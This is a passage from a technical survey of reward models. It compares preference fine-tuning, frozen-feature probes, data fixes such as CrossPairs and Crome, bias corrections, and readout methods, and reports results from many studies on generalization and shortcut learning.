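HPSv3 was 10 points better at predicting preferences and 13 points worse at visual understanding. It did worse on seven of the eight tests, all except counting up to ten.

Careless labeling is an unlikely explanation. For most of the data, Ma and colleagues had 9 to 19 people judge each pair, and they trained only on pairs with an agreement score above 95 percent. Using a loss that allows for uncertain labels raised accuracy on their own test set only from 76.3 to 76.9 percent.

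Some of the 13-point gap, however, may come from a difference between two generations of Qwen rather than from preference training. Su and colleagues say HPSv3 was fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but Ma and colleagues started from its predecessor, Qwen2-VL-7B. The training configuration published by Mizzen AI, the company behind HPSv3, also lists Qwen2-VL-7B.

Two smaller experiments avoid this problem because Su and colleagues trained the reward models themselves. With Qwen3-2B, a vision-language model of 2 billion parameters, preference training raised preference accuracy from 55.3 to 66.3 percent but lowered the visual understanding score from 85.4 to 78.4. With SmolVLM2, a model of similar size but different design, preference accuracy rose less, from 55.7 to 58.4 percent, but visual understanding fell by about as much, from 76.1 to 69.4.

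### Attempts to preserve visual understanding

If the fall came from training too much of the network, smaller updates should prevent it. Su and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-2B for three epochs on ImageRewardDB. Their standard setup already updated only the last nine layers of the language model, about a third of its weights, and left the image encoder frozen. They then tried LoRA of rank 8 and rank 2 on those nine layers, and full training of only the last four. Each run began with a random linear head.

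All three methods preserved slightly more visual understanding than the standard setup but predicted preferences less well. Rank-2 LoRA and the four-layer version predicted preferences worst and preserved the most visual understanding, though still far less than the original model's 85.4 percent.

Merging the original and fine-tuned backbones didn't help either. Su and colleagues averaged the two sets of weights in different proportions. To keep the weights compatible, they first trained the head alone for an epoch, as in LP-FT. Preference accuracy was highest without merging. Visual understanding fell below a straight line between the two unmerged backbones' scores, and was especially poor when the merged backbone was close to the original.

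Training without a new head was the only change to the training method that preserved visual understanding. Su and colleagues applied the pairwise loss to the model's probability of answering "Yes" and again trained the last nine layers. Visual understanding started near its original level and declined only mildly, but preference accuracy ended about 2 points lower than with a new head.

The form of the loss may partly explain those 2 points. It puts the difference between two probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula, and that difference can't exceed 1, so the model can't predict a preference with more than σ(1), or 73 percent, confidence, however much better one image is. A loss that used the log-odds of "Yes" would not have this limit, but Su and colleagues do not report one.

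### Pairs with one image and two prompts

Su and colleagues concluded that the pairs themselves had to change. They added CrossPairs, each of which combines one image with two prompts, one correct and one incorrect.

To see what this does, write v for an image and c for a prompt, and let s(v) be the average reward of the image over all prompts. This part of the reward reflects how good the image looks whatever the prompt. The remainder, m(v, c) = r(v, c) − s(v), reflects how well the image matches this particular prompt. For an ordinary pair, with images v₁ and v₂, the score difference is

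r(v₁, c) − r(v₂, c) = [s(v₁) − s(v₂)] + [m(v₁, c) − m(v₂, c)].

Training can raise this difference through either bracket. For a CrossPair, with prompts c₁ and c₂, the difference is

r(v, c₁) − r(v, c₂) = m(v, c₁) − m(v, c₂).

The term s(v) occurs on both sides and cancels, so a better eye for attractive images can't lower the loss.

Suppose the prompt is "three red cups", and one image is sharp and shows three cups while the other is blurred and shows two. A reward model that can't count might score them 1.2 and 0.4 on looks alone. It then gives the right choice a 69 percent probability, and further training on such pairs can raise that figure by rewarding sharpness even more. If the comparison is instead between the prompts "three red cups" and "two red cups" for the sharp image, the model scores both the same, so its prediction stays at 50 percent and its loss at 0.69, however much it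 rewards sharpness.

Unlike ordinary pairs, CrossPairs do not cancel a score that depends only on the prompt, so a model could lower its loss by learning which descriptions sound more natural. Ordinary pairs have the opposite weakness, which is a good reason to mix the two kinds.

Su and colleagues made 37,444 CrossPairs from existing datasets of questions and statements about images, without new human labels. They changed true counts by one and reversed positions such as left and right. They mixed these pairs with 119,765 ordinary ones and trained Qwen3-2B as before. The table gives the results for preferences and some of the visual tests.

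| Test | Original model | Ordinary pairs only | With CrossPairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences (ImageRewardDB) | 55.3% | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| Visual understanding, average of eight | 85.4% | 78.4% | 85.3% |
| Winoground (same words, different arrangement) | 75.9% | 66.8% | 71.6% |
| WhatsUp (positions) | 91.2% | 73.2% | 92.2% |
| CV-Relation (positions) | 87.3% | 78.9% | 74.5% |
| CV-Count (counting) | 60.4% | 59.0% | 71.7% |

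The average recovered almost completely, with no loss of preference accuracy and hardly any gain. On Pick-a-Pic, a preference dataset the models had not seen, accuracy rose from 63.2 to 63.6 percent, a difference of two pairs out of 500.

The results were also uneven across the tests in the average. Counting ended well above its original level, but Winoground stayed 4 points below its own, and one of the two position tests fell further than it had without CrossPairs. The new pairs seem to have taught some skills rather than restored everything preference training weakened.

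All eight tests have the same form as the CrossPairs, so the model could have improved on them by learning which descriptions sound natural. That can't explain its gain on MJ-Bench, where people judged which of two generated images better fits one prompt, because a score for the prompt alone would be the same for both images. CrossPairs raised accuracy there from 62.4 to 68.0 percent. Accuracy also rose from 61.5 to 68.4 percent on prompts about actions, which none of the new pairs targeted.

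The difference was largest when Su and colleagues used the reward models to train an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, by reinforcement learning. They tested the generator on GenEval, a set of prompts that specify objects, colors, positions and numbers. Accuracy fell from about 46 percent after 10 iterations to about 39 percent after 50 with the reward model trained only on ordinary pairs, but rose to 61.5 percent with the CrossPairs model. The two reward models had the same accuracy on held-out preferences, so that measure did not predict the difference. When the reward models were used only to pick the best of several images, the gap between them was small and not always consistent.

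### Lost features or a poor readout

Su and colleagues write that preference training causes the model's visual abilities to be "catastrophically forgotten". If they are right, their result reflects damaged features as well as faulty data. But their comparison also changes how the answer is read, from the original model's probability of "Yes" to the reward model's new linear head. A head that made poor use of intact features would lower the score too.

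Three of their results suggest that the head is at least partly responsible. One is that early checkpoints had worse visual understanding than later ones. If training had gradually erased the features, the early checkpoints should have been the best. A head that starts at random and slowly learns which features to use would explain this order, but so would quick damage to the features followed by partial repair.

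The merging experiment is more informative. The merged models all used the head from the fine-tuned model. They scored lowest on visual understanding when their backbone was close to the original, even though such a backbone must have kept nearly all of the original visual ability. A head that doesn't suit the features can therefore produce low scores without any real damage to the backbone. But the fully fine-tuned model's head and backbone had trained together, so the same mismatch may not explain its lower score.

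The third result is that training through "Yes", with the same pairs and the same nine layers, preserved most of the visual understanding. This is also a problem for the strongest form of the faulty-data view, because the data had the same shortcuts in both cases. But the "Yes" model learned the preferences less well, so it may have learned less of the shortcuts too.

A further experiment suggests that the backbone also matters. Su and colleagues used the material behind the CrossPairs for ordinary question-and-answer training through the model's text output, and trained the reward head only on human preferences. Visual understanding, measured through the reward head, was 82.2 percent with this material and 78.4 percent without it. Because the head was not trained on the visual questions, the extra training could have improved its scores only by changing the backbone.

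The direct test would be to train one linear probe for visual understanding on the backbone's features before preference training and another on its features afterward. If both probes did equally well, the features would have kept the information. Su and colleagues don't report this test or what the fine-tuned backbone would answer through its "Yes" output. Their results are good evidence that ordinary preference pairs provide too little training in visual understanding, but they don't show how much of the original ability remained in the features.

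### Which biases a simple correction removes

Researchers can run a similar check on reward models for text by trying to correct a bias without changing the backbone. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models this way: three from the Skywork series, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older model based on DeBERTa.

One test of length bias used grade-school mathematics problems with three answers each: a wrong one, a correct one of similar length, and a correct one almost three times as long. A reward model without length bias should rank the two correct answers above the wrong one equally often.

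The correction uses the average hidden state of the long answers minus that of the short ones. Scaled to length one, this difference is a direction p, and the correction removes the component along p from every hidden state:

h_new = h − (p · h)p.

With a linear head w, this correction gives exactly the same reward as leaving h alone and making a small change to the head, replacing w with w − (w · p)p.

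| Reward model | Correct answer, normal length | Correct answer, long | Long, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The DeBERTa model rewarded length so strongly that it looked competent on long answers, but it did no better than chance when answers were similar in length. The four newer models had the opposite bias. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this went too far. If so, the data can create a bias in either direction.

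For the newer models, the correction closed about a quarter to three quarters of the gap and changed accuracy on answers of normal length by less than 1 point. The backbones must therefore have contained the information needed to rank many of the long answers correctly, but the heads had used it badly. The faulty-data view predicts this result, which is hard to explain by lost features.

Expressions of doubt gave a similar result. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, accuracy fell by 22.6 points on average. After the correction, the drop was below 2 points for every model. The models' scores also depended on the correct answer's position in a list of options, and correcting for this helped some models but had no effect on others. Applying the length, doubt and position corrections together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only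 slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 percent.

In practice the length correction helped only a little. When the reward models chose among 64 answers to mathematics problems, it raised average accuracy from 62.1 to 62.8 percent, and all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model.

The same method failed for sycophancy, the tendency to reward agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favored the wrong answer in 24 to 63 percent of cases. Removing a direction for agreement usually reduced these errors but also reduced agreement with users who were right. On one set of tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B's rate of giving in to wrong suggestions fell from 36.5 to 16.0 percent, while its rate of accepting helpful ones fell from 57.0 to 16.8 percent. For AllenAI-Llama-8B on mathematics, the correction raised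 the first rate and lowered the second.

The likely reason is that the models represent both kinds of agreement in much the same way. In most of the models, a linear classifier trained on the hidden states could barely distinguish them. Such a bias might come from faulty preference pairs, from features that lack the necessary distinction, or from features that contain it in a form a linear head can't use. Fein and colleagues tested only finished reward models, so their results can't separate these causes.

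Fein and colleagues also found that rewards correlate with how typical a response is of particular language models. The average correlation was only about 0.1, but for text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it was between 0.18 and 0.37 in all five reward models. They interpret this as a bias toward familiar styles. But they did not control for quality, and text typical of a better model may deserve a higher reward.

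The data can't be the only cause of these biases. The three Skywork models used the same training pipeline but different backbones, and they favored the user's wrong answer in 24, 31 and 43 percent of cases, with the highest rate in the model with the smallest backbone.

### Better pairs for text

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, tried to repair text training data with Crome, a method that resembles CrossPairs. In Crome, a language model lists the qualities that make an answer good, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites existing answers to improve or worsen one of these qualities while changing the rest as little as possible. Each original and its rewritten version form a new pair with a known winner.

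Crome also takes two answers to one question, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels the pair a tie. Neither answer is now relevant, so any remaining score difference comes from properties such as length or style. For a score difference Δ, the loss on a tie is

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is lowest, at 0.69, when Δ is zero. If the model gives one answer 0.8 more than the other, the loss is 0.77. The ties thus penalize the prompt-independent rewards that Mao and colleagues observed. The developers don't need to know in advance which shortcuts the model uses.

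Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons with responses to other prompts. They started from the same preference dataset, UltraFeedback, each time. These are the results on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, with a backbone of 9 billion parameters and the Bradley-Terry loss:

| Training data | Average | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
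|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 79.1% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| RRM | 83.5% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| Crome | 85.5% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Better data raised the average score by 6 points without protecting the backbone. Most of Crome's advantage over RRM was on safety, and RRM still did better on difficult chat.

The new pairs also helped on less familiar inputs. On reWordBench, which paraphrases texts or adds irrelevant material to them without changing their meaning, accuracy rose from 60.0 percent with the original pairs to 64.7 percent with RRM and 67.9 percent with Crome. These figures are for reward models that read both responses together, and for new pairs written by Gemma-3-27B, an open model.

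Some of the improvement may come from the language model that writes the new pairs, because those pairs also reflect its criteria for a good answer. For reward models that read both responses together, Crome raised RewardBench scores over training on the original pairs by 6.6 points when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the new pairs and by 4.5 points when Gemma-3-27B did.

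## The case for small reward heads on frozen features

Advocates of small reward heads argue that pretraining covers so much more text than preference training that a language model's hidden states should already distinguish accurate responses from inaccurate ones and polite ones from rude ones. On this view, preference training only has to select and weight existing features, and a few thousand new weights are enough. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) argue similarly in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* that better generalization comes from drawing out specific representations the model already has.

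Freezing the backbone prevents feature distortion and leaves less room for overfitting. Developers can also compute the hidden states once and reuse them for any number of heads. However, the approach fails if the pretrained features don't capture a quality that affects people's judgments, or capture it in a form that a small head can't use.

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) shows how weak the preference signal in frozen features can be. Probes of a frozen model with 2.6 billion parameters were tested on HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences published by Anthropic. A linear probe picked the preferred reply in 61.5 percent of pairs, and a small nonlinear network did so in 64.9 percent. Both did better than simple rules such as choosing the longer reply. After correcting the evaluation, the author withdrew the accuracies of 95.2 and 84.5 percent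 reported in earlier versions. Larger models may well encode preferences more clearly.

### The GENIES tests

Clymer and colleagues made the first broad comparison between ordinary fine-tuning and methods that read a model's internal features, testing reward models on unfamiliar inputs. They built 69 distribution shifts, each with separate datasets for training and testing. Most experiments used LLaMA-30B, a language model with about 30 billion parameters, and around 650 training pairs.

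Some of the shifts are simply large, such as training a reward model to judge Python programs and then testing it on answers about US history. Others test for a particular mistake by separating two criteria that favor the same response in the training data. In one, the instruction comes with an offer of $100 for disobeying it. In another, the instruction is to give a wrong answer, so a reward model that has learned to prefer correct answers will choose the response that disobeys the instruction.

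With LoRA, the reward model trained on Python reached 84 percent accuracy on US history. But reward models trained on ordinary instructions often scored disobedient responses higher when the instruction offered a reward for disobedience. Clymer and colleagues compared the LoRA models with a rule that needs no training and picks the response whose tokens are, on average, more probable under the original language model. Across the test pairs, the LoRA models picked the same response as this rule 70 percent of the time and the correct response only 66 percent of the time.

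The models may have learned the rule as a shortcut because it works on the training pairs. The evidence for this was weak, since the rule's accuracy in training hardly predicted how often the models later made the same mistakes as the rule (a correlation of 0.2). Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that features common in pretraining text, such as an agreeable tone, are easier for training to pick up. If so, pretraining supplies easily learned wrong criteria along with the right ones, and a frozen backbone preserves both.

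### A score for generalization

For the GENIES benchmark, Clymer and colleagues selected 15 diverse shifts on which standard fine-tuning did badly. They scored each method by its differential elicitation,

DE = (S − Z) / T.

S is the method's accuracy on the test data after training on the other dataset. Z is the accuracy of the untrained probability rule. T, an estimate of what the model is capable of, is the best accuracy any method reached after training on data like the test data. If S is 70 percent, Z is 50 percent and T is 95 percent, the score is (70 − 50)/95, or 21 percent. A method that reached T on all 15 shifts would score about 48 percent on average, and random guessing scored −1 percent.

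The most successful method was Mass Mean Shift, which has no reward head in the usual sense. It uses the outputs of attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between tokens. For each attention head a, it averages the outputs at the last token over all preferred responses, giving μₐ⁺, and over all rejected ones, giving μₐ⁻. It then scores a new pair by

(1/48) Σₐ cos(hₐ(A) − hₐ(B), μₐ⁺ − μₐ⁻),

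and chooses response A if the result is positive. The sum covers the 48 attention heads whose outputs best predict preferences in the training data. The backbone doesn't change, and the directions come from averages instead of gradient descent.

An example shows why averages might resist shortcuts. Suppose preferred responses in training are on average 1 unit more accurate and 1 unit shorter than rejected ones, with a standard deviation across pairs of 1 for the accuracy difference and 0.1 for the length difference. The mean difference gives accuracy and brevity equal weight. A classifier fitted to predict the labels divides each mean by its variance (if the differences are independent and normally distributed), so it gives brevity 100 times the weight of accuracy. Now suppose the better response in the test data is 1 unit more accurate but 1 unit longer. The mean-difference score is 1 −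 1 = 0, so that method performs at chance, while the fitted classifier is wrong nearly every time.

### What the frozen features gained

The results for the main methods were as follows. Familiar accuracy is for models trained and tested on the same kind of data.

| Method | Differential elicitation | Familiar accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass Mean Shift | 12% | 86% | 0.30 |
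| Linear artificial tomography (layer averages) | 9% | 84% | 0.29 |
| Contrastive representation arithmetic | 9% | 85% | 0.29 |
| Contrast-consistent search (no labels) | 4% | 53% | not reported |
| LoRA | 4% | 94% | 0.37 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 1% | 61% | 0.51 |
| Prompt tuning | −1% | 84% | 0.34 |

LoRA was 8 points more accurate than Mass Mean Shift on familiar data but did worse on the hard shifts, as advocates of frozen features would predict. Their scores on the hard shifts correspond to accuracies of very roughly 55 percent for LoRA and 63 percent for Mass Mean Shift, so both were much closer to guessing than to the accuracy the model was capable of. Across all the large shifts, such as from Python to history, both methods had a score of 7 percent.

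Nearly all of Mass Mean Shift's lead over LoRA on the 15 hard shifts comes from two of them. One tests sycophancy. The other resembles the example above, because the preferred response was always the shorter one in training and the longer one in the test. LoRA apparently got almost all of those test pairs wrong, while Mass Mean Shift got about 60 percent right. On the other 13, both methods average about 10 percent.

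Mass Mean Shift was close to random or worse on six of the 15 shifts. It did clearly worse than guessing when instructions asked for a wrong answer, and when it compared two good responses after training on poor ones. The mean difference contains everything that distinguishes preferred from rejected responses in the training data, including correctness, a helpful tone and obedience to the instruction. Averaging can dilute a shortcut, but it doesn't separate the quality the developer intended from the others.

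Average accuracy on unfamiliar data therefore doesn't establish that a reward model learned the intended criterion. A model that prefers text resembling good answers on the internet will do well on history questions, where such answers usually follow the instruction too. Only a test where the two criteria favor different answers can show which one the model learned. With LoRA, taking just 6 of the 650 training pairs from the test distribution also corrected the sycophancy, but the length shortcut persisted even when 10 percent of the pairs contradicted it.

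Clymer and colleagues compared the frozen methods only with LoRA fine-tuning on a compressed backbone, so their results don't cover full fine-tuning. Freezing the backbone's weights is also not enough by itself. Prompt tuning leaves those weights unchanged and learns extra input vectors, but it did no better than guessing. The frozen methods were better calibrated partly because of an extra step, in which the researchers fitted a logistic curve to the training data to turn those methods' scores into probabilities.

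### Features that training makes easier to read

Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found evidence that freezing the backbone can prevent a model from using some of its useful knowledge. They studied strong language models trained on labels from weaker ones, and compared linear probes with fine-tuning on a group of standard language tasks. With correct labels, a linear probe on the final hidden states averaged 72 percent accuracy, and fine-tuning averaged 82 percent.

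They then fine-tuned the strong model on the weak model's faulty labels and trained a new probe on the resulting features with correct labels. The probe reached 78 percent accuracy, closing 60 percent of the gap. Training on partly wrong labels had made the right answers easier to recover with a linear head. This is the opposite of what we would expect if fine-tuning distorted the features. However, the test data were familiar, and Kumar and colleagues' theory allows fine-tuning to do better on familiar data.

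Burns and colleagues adapted the backbone of a reward model without using preference labels. Before reward training, they trained the language model to predict the text of both preferred and rejected responses, without telling it which was which. The strong model then recovered about 10 to 20 percentage points more of the performance gap between the weak and strong models, even though the strong reference model received the same extra training. The features may therefore benefit from training on relevant text even if the preference labels never affect them.

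*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) builds a theory of reward learning on the same observation. It assumes that pretraining has given the strong model knowledge of the directions relevant to a task, and analyzes how fine-tuning on a weak model's rewards elicits that knowledge. Under that assumption, full fine-tuning can still be the better way to use knowledge that comes mostly from pretraining.

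Outside reward modeling, few studies compare probes with fine-tuned models under distribution shift, and their results are mixed. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares methods for detecting how a model's behavior has changed. A probe beat both a LoRA-based method and a newer method that processes the changes layer by layer on one of three unfamiliar test sets, but lost to the newer method on the other two. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's Gemini models perform poorly on long contexts and multi-turn conversations. The hidden states may change on such inputs even though the weights that compute them stay fixed.

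### Which layer to read

A probe can read any layer, but Burns and colleagues used only the last, which is also the default for reward models. The last layer may be a poor choice for a frozen backbone, since its main function in pretraining is to predict the next token. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) reports that when new images differ from the pretraining data, probes on the final layers of image networks perform worse, while probes on intermediate layers decline less. The best place to probe within a layer also depended on how much the images differed.

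In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern in reward models for text and images. They froze vision-language models from the Qwen3-VL series and trained a linear head on the average hidden state of the response's tokens. In the smallest version, with 2 billion parameters, the head had only 2,048 weights. The best layer was always below the top:

| Backbone | Total layers | Best layer, counted down from the top |
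|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 28 | 4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 36 | 6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36 | 12 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64 | 12 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 40 | 12 |

In the 4B model, reading features from the best layer instead of the last raised accuracy from 57.5 to 63.3 percent on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, a preference benchmark. Li and colleagues had used this benchmark to choose the layer, so the gain may be slightly inflated. On VL-RewardBench, which they had not used to choose the layer, accuracy rose less, from 65.9 to 68.0 percent. Some of fine-tuning's advantage over a last-layer probe may therefore come from the probe reading the wrong layer.

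Optimizer settings mattered far less. Li and colleagues tried 540 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and reward scale. All fitted the familiar pairs almost perfectly, and choosing among them by performance on unfamiliar data made practically no difference.

### Which pairs to train on

Training the heads required no human preference labels. Li and colleagues took captions that people had written for images, made a worse version of each, for example by changing "a red fence" to "a blue fence", and used the original as the preferred response. These pairs resemble the CrossPairs of Su and colleagues, since the two captions in most pairs differ in a fact and little else.

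With a frozen backbone, it is possible to describe exactly what such pairs teach. Let d be the hidden state of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, β a fixed scale for the rewards, and λ the strength of a penalty on the squared size of the head. The best head then satisfies

w = (β/λ) · E[σ(−βw · d) d],

where E is the average over training pairs. The factor σ(−βw · d) is the probability that the head still gives to the wrong ordering, so pairs that it gets wrong count for more. When the penalty is very strong, w is close to zero and this factor is about one half for every pair. The head then points in the direction of the plain average of d, which is the direction Mass Mean Shift uses. As the penalty weakens, the head depends more on the pairs that remain difficult. (The optimizer in the experiments, AdamW, does not reach exactly this solution.)

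The next table compares training on 15,000 edited captions with training on 15,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, a curated preference dataset for image descriptions. All rows use the 2B backbone. The VL-RewardBench figures exclude examples that also appear in RLAIF-V.

| Training pairs | Backbone | Multimodal RewardBench, main categories | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited captions | Frozen | 57.4% | 74.7% |
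| RLAIF-V | Frozen | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| RLAIF-V | Fully trained | 61.3% | 72.7% |

The frozen head did well with edited captions but poorly with the curated pairs. It predicted only 55 percent of held-out RLAIF-V preferences, so a linear head at that layer could hardly use the information those preferences depend on. Training the whole backbone on the same pairs improved results on both benchmarks. A small head may therefore be enough when the training pairs isolate differences that the features already represent clearly, but ordinary preference pairs may require new or rearranged features. The edited captions were also much longer than the RLAIF-V responses, which the comparison does not control for, and each result comes from a single run.

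With a frozen 32-billion-parameter backbone, the reward head scored 72.4 percent on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8 percent for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. But on a third benchmark, Multimodal RewardBench 2, the same backbone scored 4.7 points higher when it gave its verdict in words than when the head scored its frozen features. The pretrained model evidently had relevant abilities that the head did not use.

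Freezing the features did not prevent the heads from learning shortcuts either. Li and colleagues found that response length alone largely determined the heads' scores on one group of safety and bias questions. Of two heads trained on edited captions, the one on the 2B backbone favored shorter responses and scored 99.8 percent, while the one on the 8B backbone favored longer responses and scored 18.7 percent. Another head, trained to prefer human captions to a language model's, scored only 36 percent on Multimodal RewardBench, well below chance, apparently because it had learned to recognize human writing.

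### Why a more accurate head can choose worse responses

In Li and colleagues' experiments, benchmark accuracy did not predict success in best-of-n sampling. In one test, an 8B model answered 500 difficult questions about photographs 16 times each. The head on the 8B backbone was more accurate than the head on the 2B backbone on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench, but it chose a correct answer for 74.0 percent of the questions, compared with 77.6 percent for the 2B head. Choosing the answer to which the original model gave the highest probability, with no reward training, reached 76.0 percent.

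The benefit of a reward model also depends on the policy. On those questions, the policy often gave wrong answers with high confidence, so its most common answer was right only 66.8 percent of the time, and all three alternatives did better. On two standard question sets, where agreement among the answers was a good sign of correctness, choosing the most common answer worked better than using the heads.

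Captions show another reason for the mismatch. When the researchers changed one fact in a caption, the heads nearly always scored the original higher, but often by less than the ordinary variation in scores among 16 captions of the same image. A head can thus detect an error when everything else stays the same and still fail to find the most truthful of 16 captions that differ in many ways.

To train the head directly for that choice, Li and colleagues used automatic checks to label the policy's own outputs, then retrained the head on 3,462 pairs of successes and failures. Without selection, about 37 percent of captions mentioned an object that was not in the image. When the retrained 2B head chose among 16 captions, the figure fell to about 32 percent, while a perfect choice would have lowered it to about 8 percent. After retraining, the head's accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 61.5 percent,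 down from 67.9 percent.

The backbone stayed the same, so the same frozen features supported both a better benchmark judge and a better caption selector, depending on the pairs used to train the head. The improvement has a narrow meaning, however, because the same check labeled the captions and measured the result. A head trained without captions from one of the two test sets still reduced errors on that set by 4.1 points.

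### Stored features and noisy labels

*Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes storing the hidden-state vectors of responses and training small reward models on those vectors alone. The models included a neural network with fewer than 600,000 weights and a collection of decision trees. With 10,000 examples, training the network took 28 seconds on a CPU, while training a 2-billion-parameter reward model with LoRA took 79 minutes on a GPU.

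They generated responses to prompts from HH-RLHF and had a gold reward model label the pairs. They then made about 5 to 45 percent of the labels wrong and varied the number of pairs from 500 to 10,000. When labels were scarce or very noisy, the small models did as well as the LoRA model or better, and their results varied less between runs. The small models matched the LoRA model throughout on harmlessness but fell behind on helpfulness, where the LoRA model gained more from additional and cleaner labels.

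We would expect this pattern if frozen features contain part of the information needed to predict the reward. A large model's freedom mostly lets it fit errors when the data is poor, but lets it improve the features when the data is good. Sun and colleagues did not test prompts from a different source, so their results support using small heads more for scarce or noisy labels than for unfamiliar inputs. Yang and colleagues' frozen baseline gives more direct evidence about unfamiliar inputs.

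### Updating only the head during reinforcement learning

Updating the reward model while the policy trains also takes little compute when the backbone is frozen. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tests such updates as a way to keep up with the policy's changing responses. The simplest version updates only the reward head, using the responses to each prompt that the current reward model scores highest and lowest as a new preference pair. The main method, R2M, also keeps the reward model's backbone frozen but adds a small module that takes the policy's hidden states as input.

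The table shows win rates after training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The dialogue results come from AlpacaEval 2 and are corrected for response length.

| Reward model during training | Dialogue, Qwen2.5-3B | Dialogue, LLaMA3-8B | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 22.7% | 29.5% | 75.2% |
| Head updated | 23.5% | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| R2M | 25.8% | 35.6% | 81.0% |

Updating the head alone helped a little on dialogue but reduced the win rate on summarization by 8 points. The pattern was the same with a second algorithm. Huang and colleagues point out that the head's new labels come from the reward model itself, which limits what the head can learn. If the reward model already prefers the wrong response, the update reinforces the mistake.

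R2M's advantage suggests that the policy's hidden states contain information that the fixed reward features lack. But the experiment does not show that freezing protects judgment, because Huang and colleagues compared the resources needed for R2M and a full backbone update, not the quality of the resulting policies. In the dialogue experiments, the frozen backbone also came from a finished reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, so its features were already the product of preference training as well as pretraining.

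### Whether labeled heads measure what their labels say

Several small heads can share one backbone. ArmoRM, a public reward model built on Llama 3 8B, has 19 linear heads with labels such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second small network uses the prompt to set each head's weight in the final reward. If the labels are accurate, developers can inspect the reward to see why a response scored well.

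An informal audit compared the heads' scores with human choices in 800 pairs from HH-RLHF. It then used HelpSteer2, in which people rated responses on five qualities, each matching one of the heads. For each quality, the audit selected pairs whose ratings differed by at least 2 points on that quality and by at most 1 point on the others. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which a head gave the higher score to the preferred or higher-rated response.

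| Head | HH-RLHF | Pairs that differ mainly in the labeled quality |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 42.9% | 67.0% |
| Correctness | 44.5% | 64.5% |
| Coherence | 46.9% | 67.1% |
| Complexity | 38.0% | 85.7% |
| Verbosity | 39.0% | 95.0% |

The labels may still be right despite the low figures for HH-RLHF. In part of that dataset, annotators chose the less harmful response, which may often have been the less helpful one, and nobody asked them to prefer complex or wordy answers. The selected pairs are a better test, and they strongly support the verbosity label. The complexity result rests on only 35 pairs. The helpfulness label is more doubtful, because some heads with other labels predicted the helpfulness ratings with up to 72 percent accuracy, better than the helpfulness head did.

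The heads' scores also overlap a great deal. Across 1,600 responses, the scores for helpfulness and correctness had a rank correlation of 0.94, although the weight vectors of the 19 heads are nearly at right angles on average. This can happen when the features vary mostly in one direction. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 3 and 1, and two heads have the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). The heads are at right angles, but their scores have a correlation of (9 − 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.8, because the first feature accounts for most of the variance in both. Separate heads on a shared backbone can therefore have different labels but rank responses in much the same way.

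## The case that the way the reward is read out decides generalization

On the fourth view, how a reward model handles unfamiliar inputs depends largely on whether the reward comes from a linear head, the model's own probabilities or a written verdict, even when the backbone and training data are the same.

### Three readouts of one backbone

An implicit reward model has no scoring head. Its reward is

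r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where π(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives to response y, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the same model gave it before training, and β is a constant. Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of response A by 5 and lowers that of response B by 3. The rewards are then 0.5 and −0.3, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference of 0.8 into a 69 percent chance that people prefer A. Developers train the model on this formula's usual loss, a procedure known as direct preference optimization (DPO). The result can also write responses, so it is a policy and a reward model at once.

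Developers can ask a generative reward model whether a response is good and use the probability of "Yes" as the reward, or show it two responses and ask for "A" or "B". The model may also write out its reasoning before it answers. The implicit and generative readouts both keep the pretrained unembedding matrix, so neither starts from a randomly initialized head.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) was an early systematic comparison of linear heads and implicit rewards. The researchers trained three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on one of three preference datasets and tested each on the other two and three more. The two readouts were about equal on familiar data, where the linear head was more accurate in 52 percent of the runs, but on unfamiliar data the linear head was more accurate in more than 90 percent. The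 implicit models' accuracy fell by 3 percent on average when the data changed, and by 7 percent at most.

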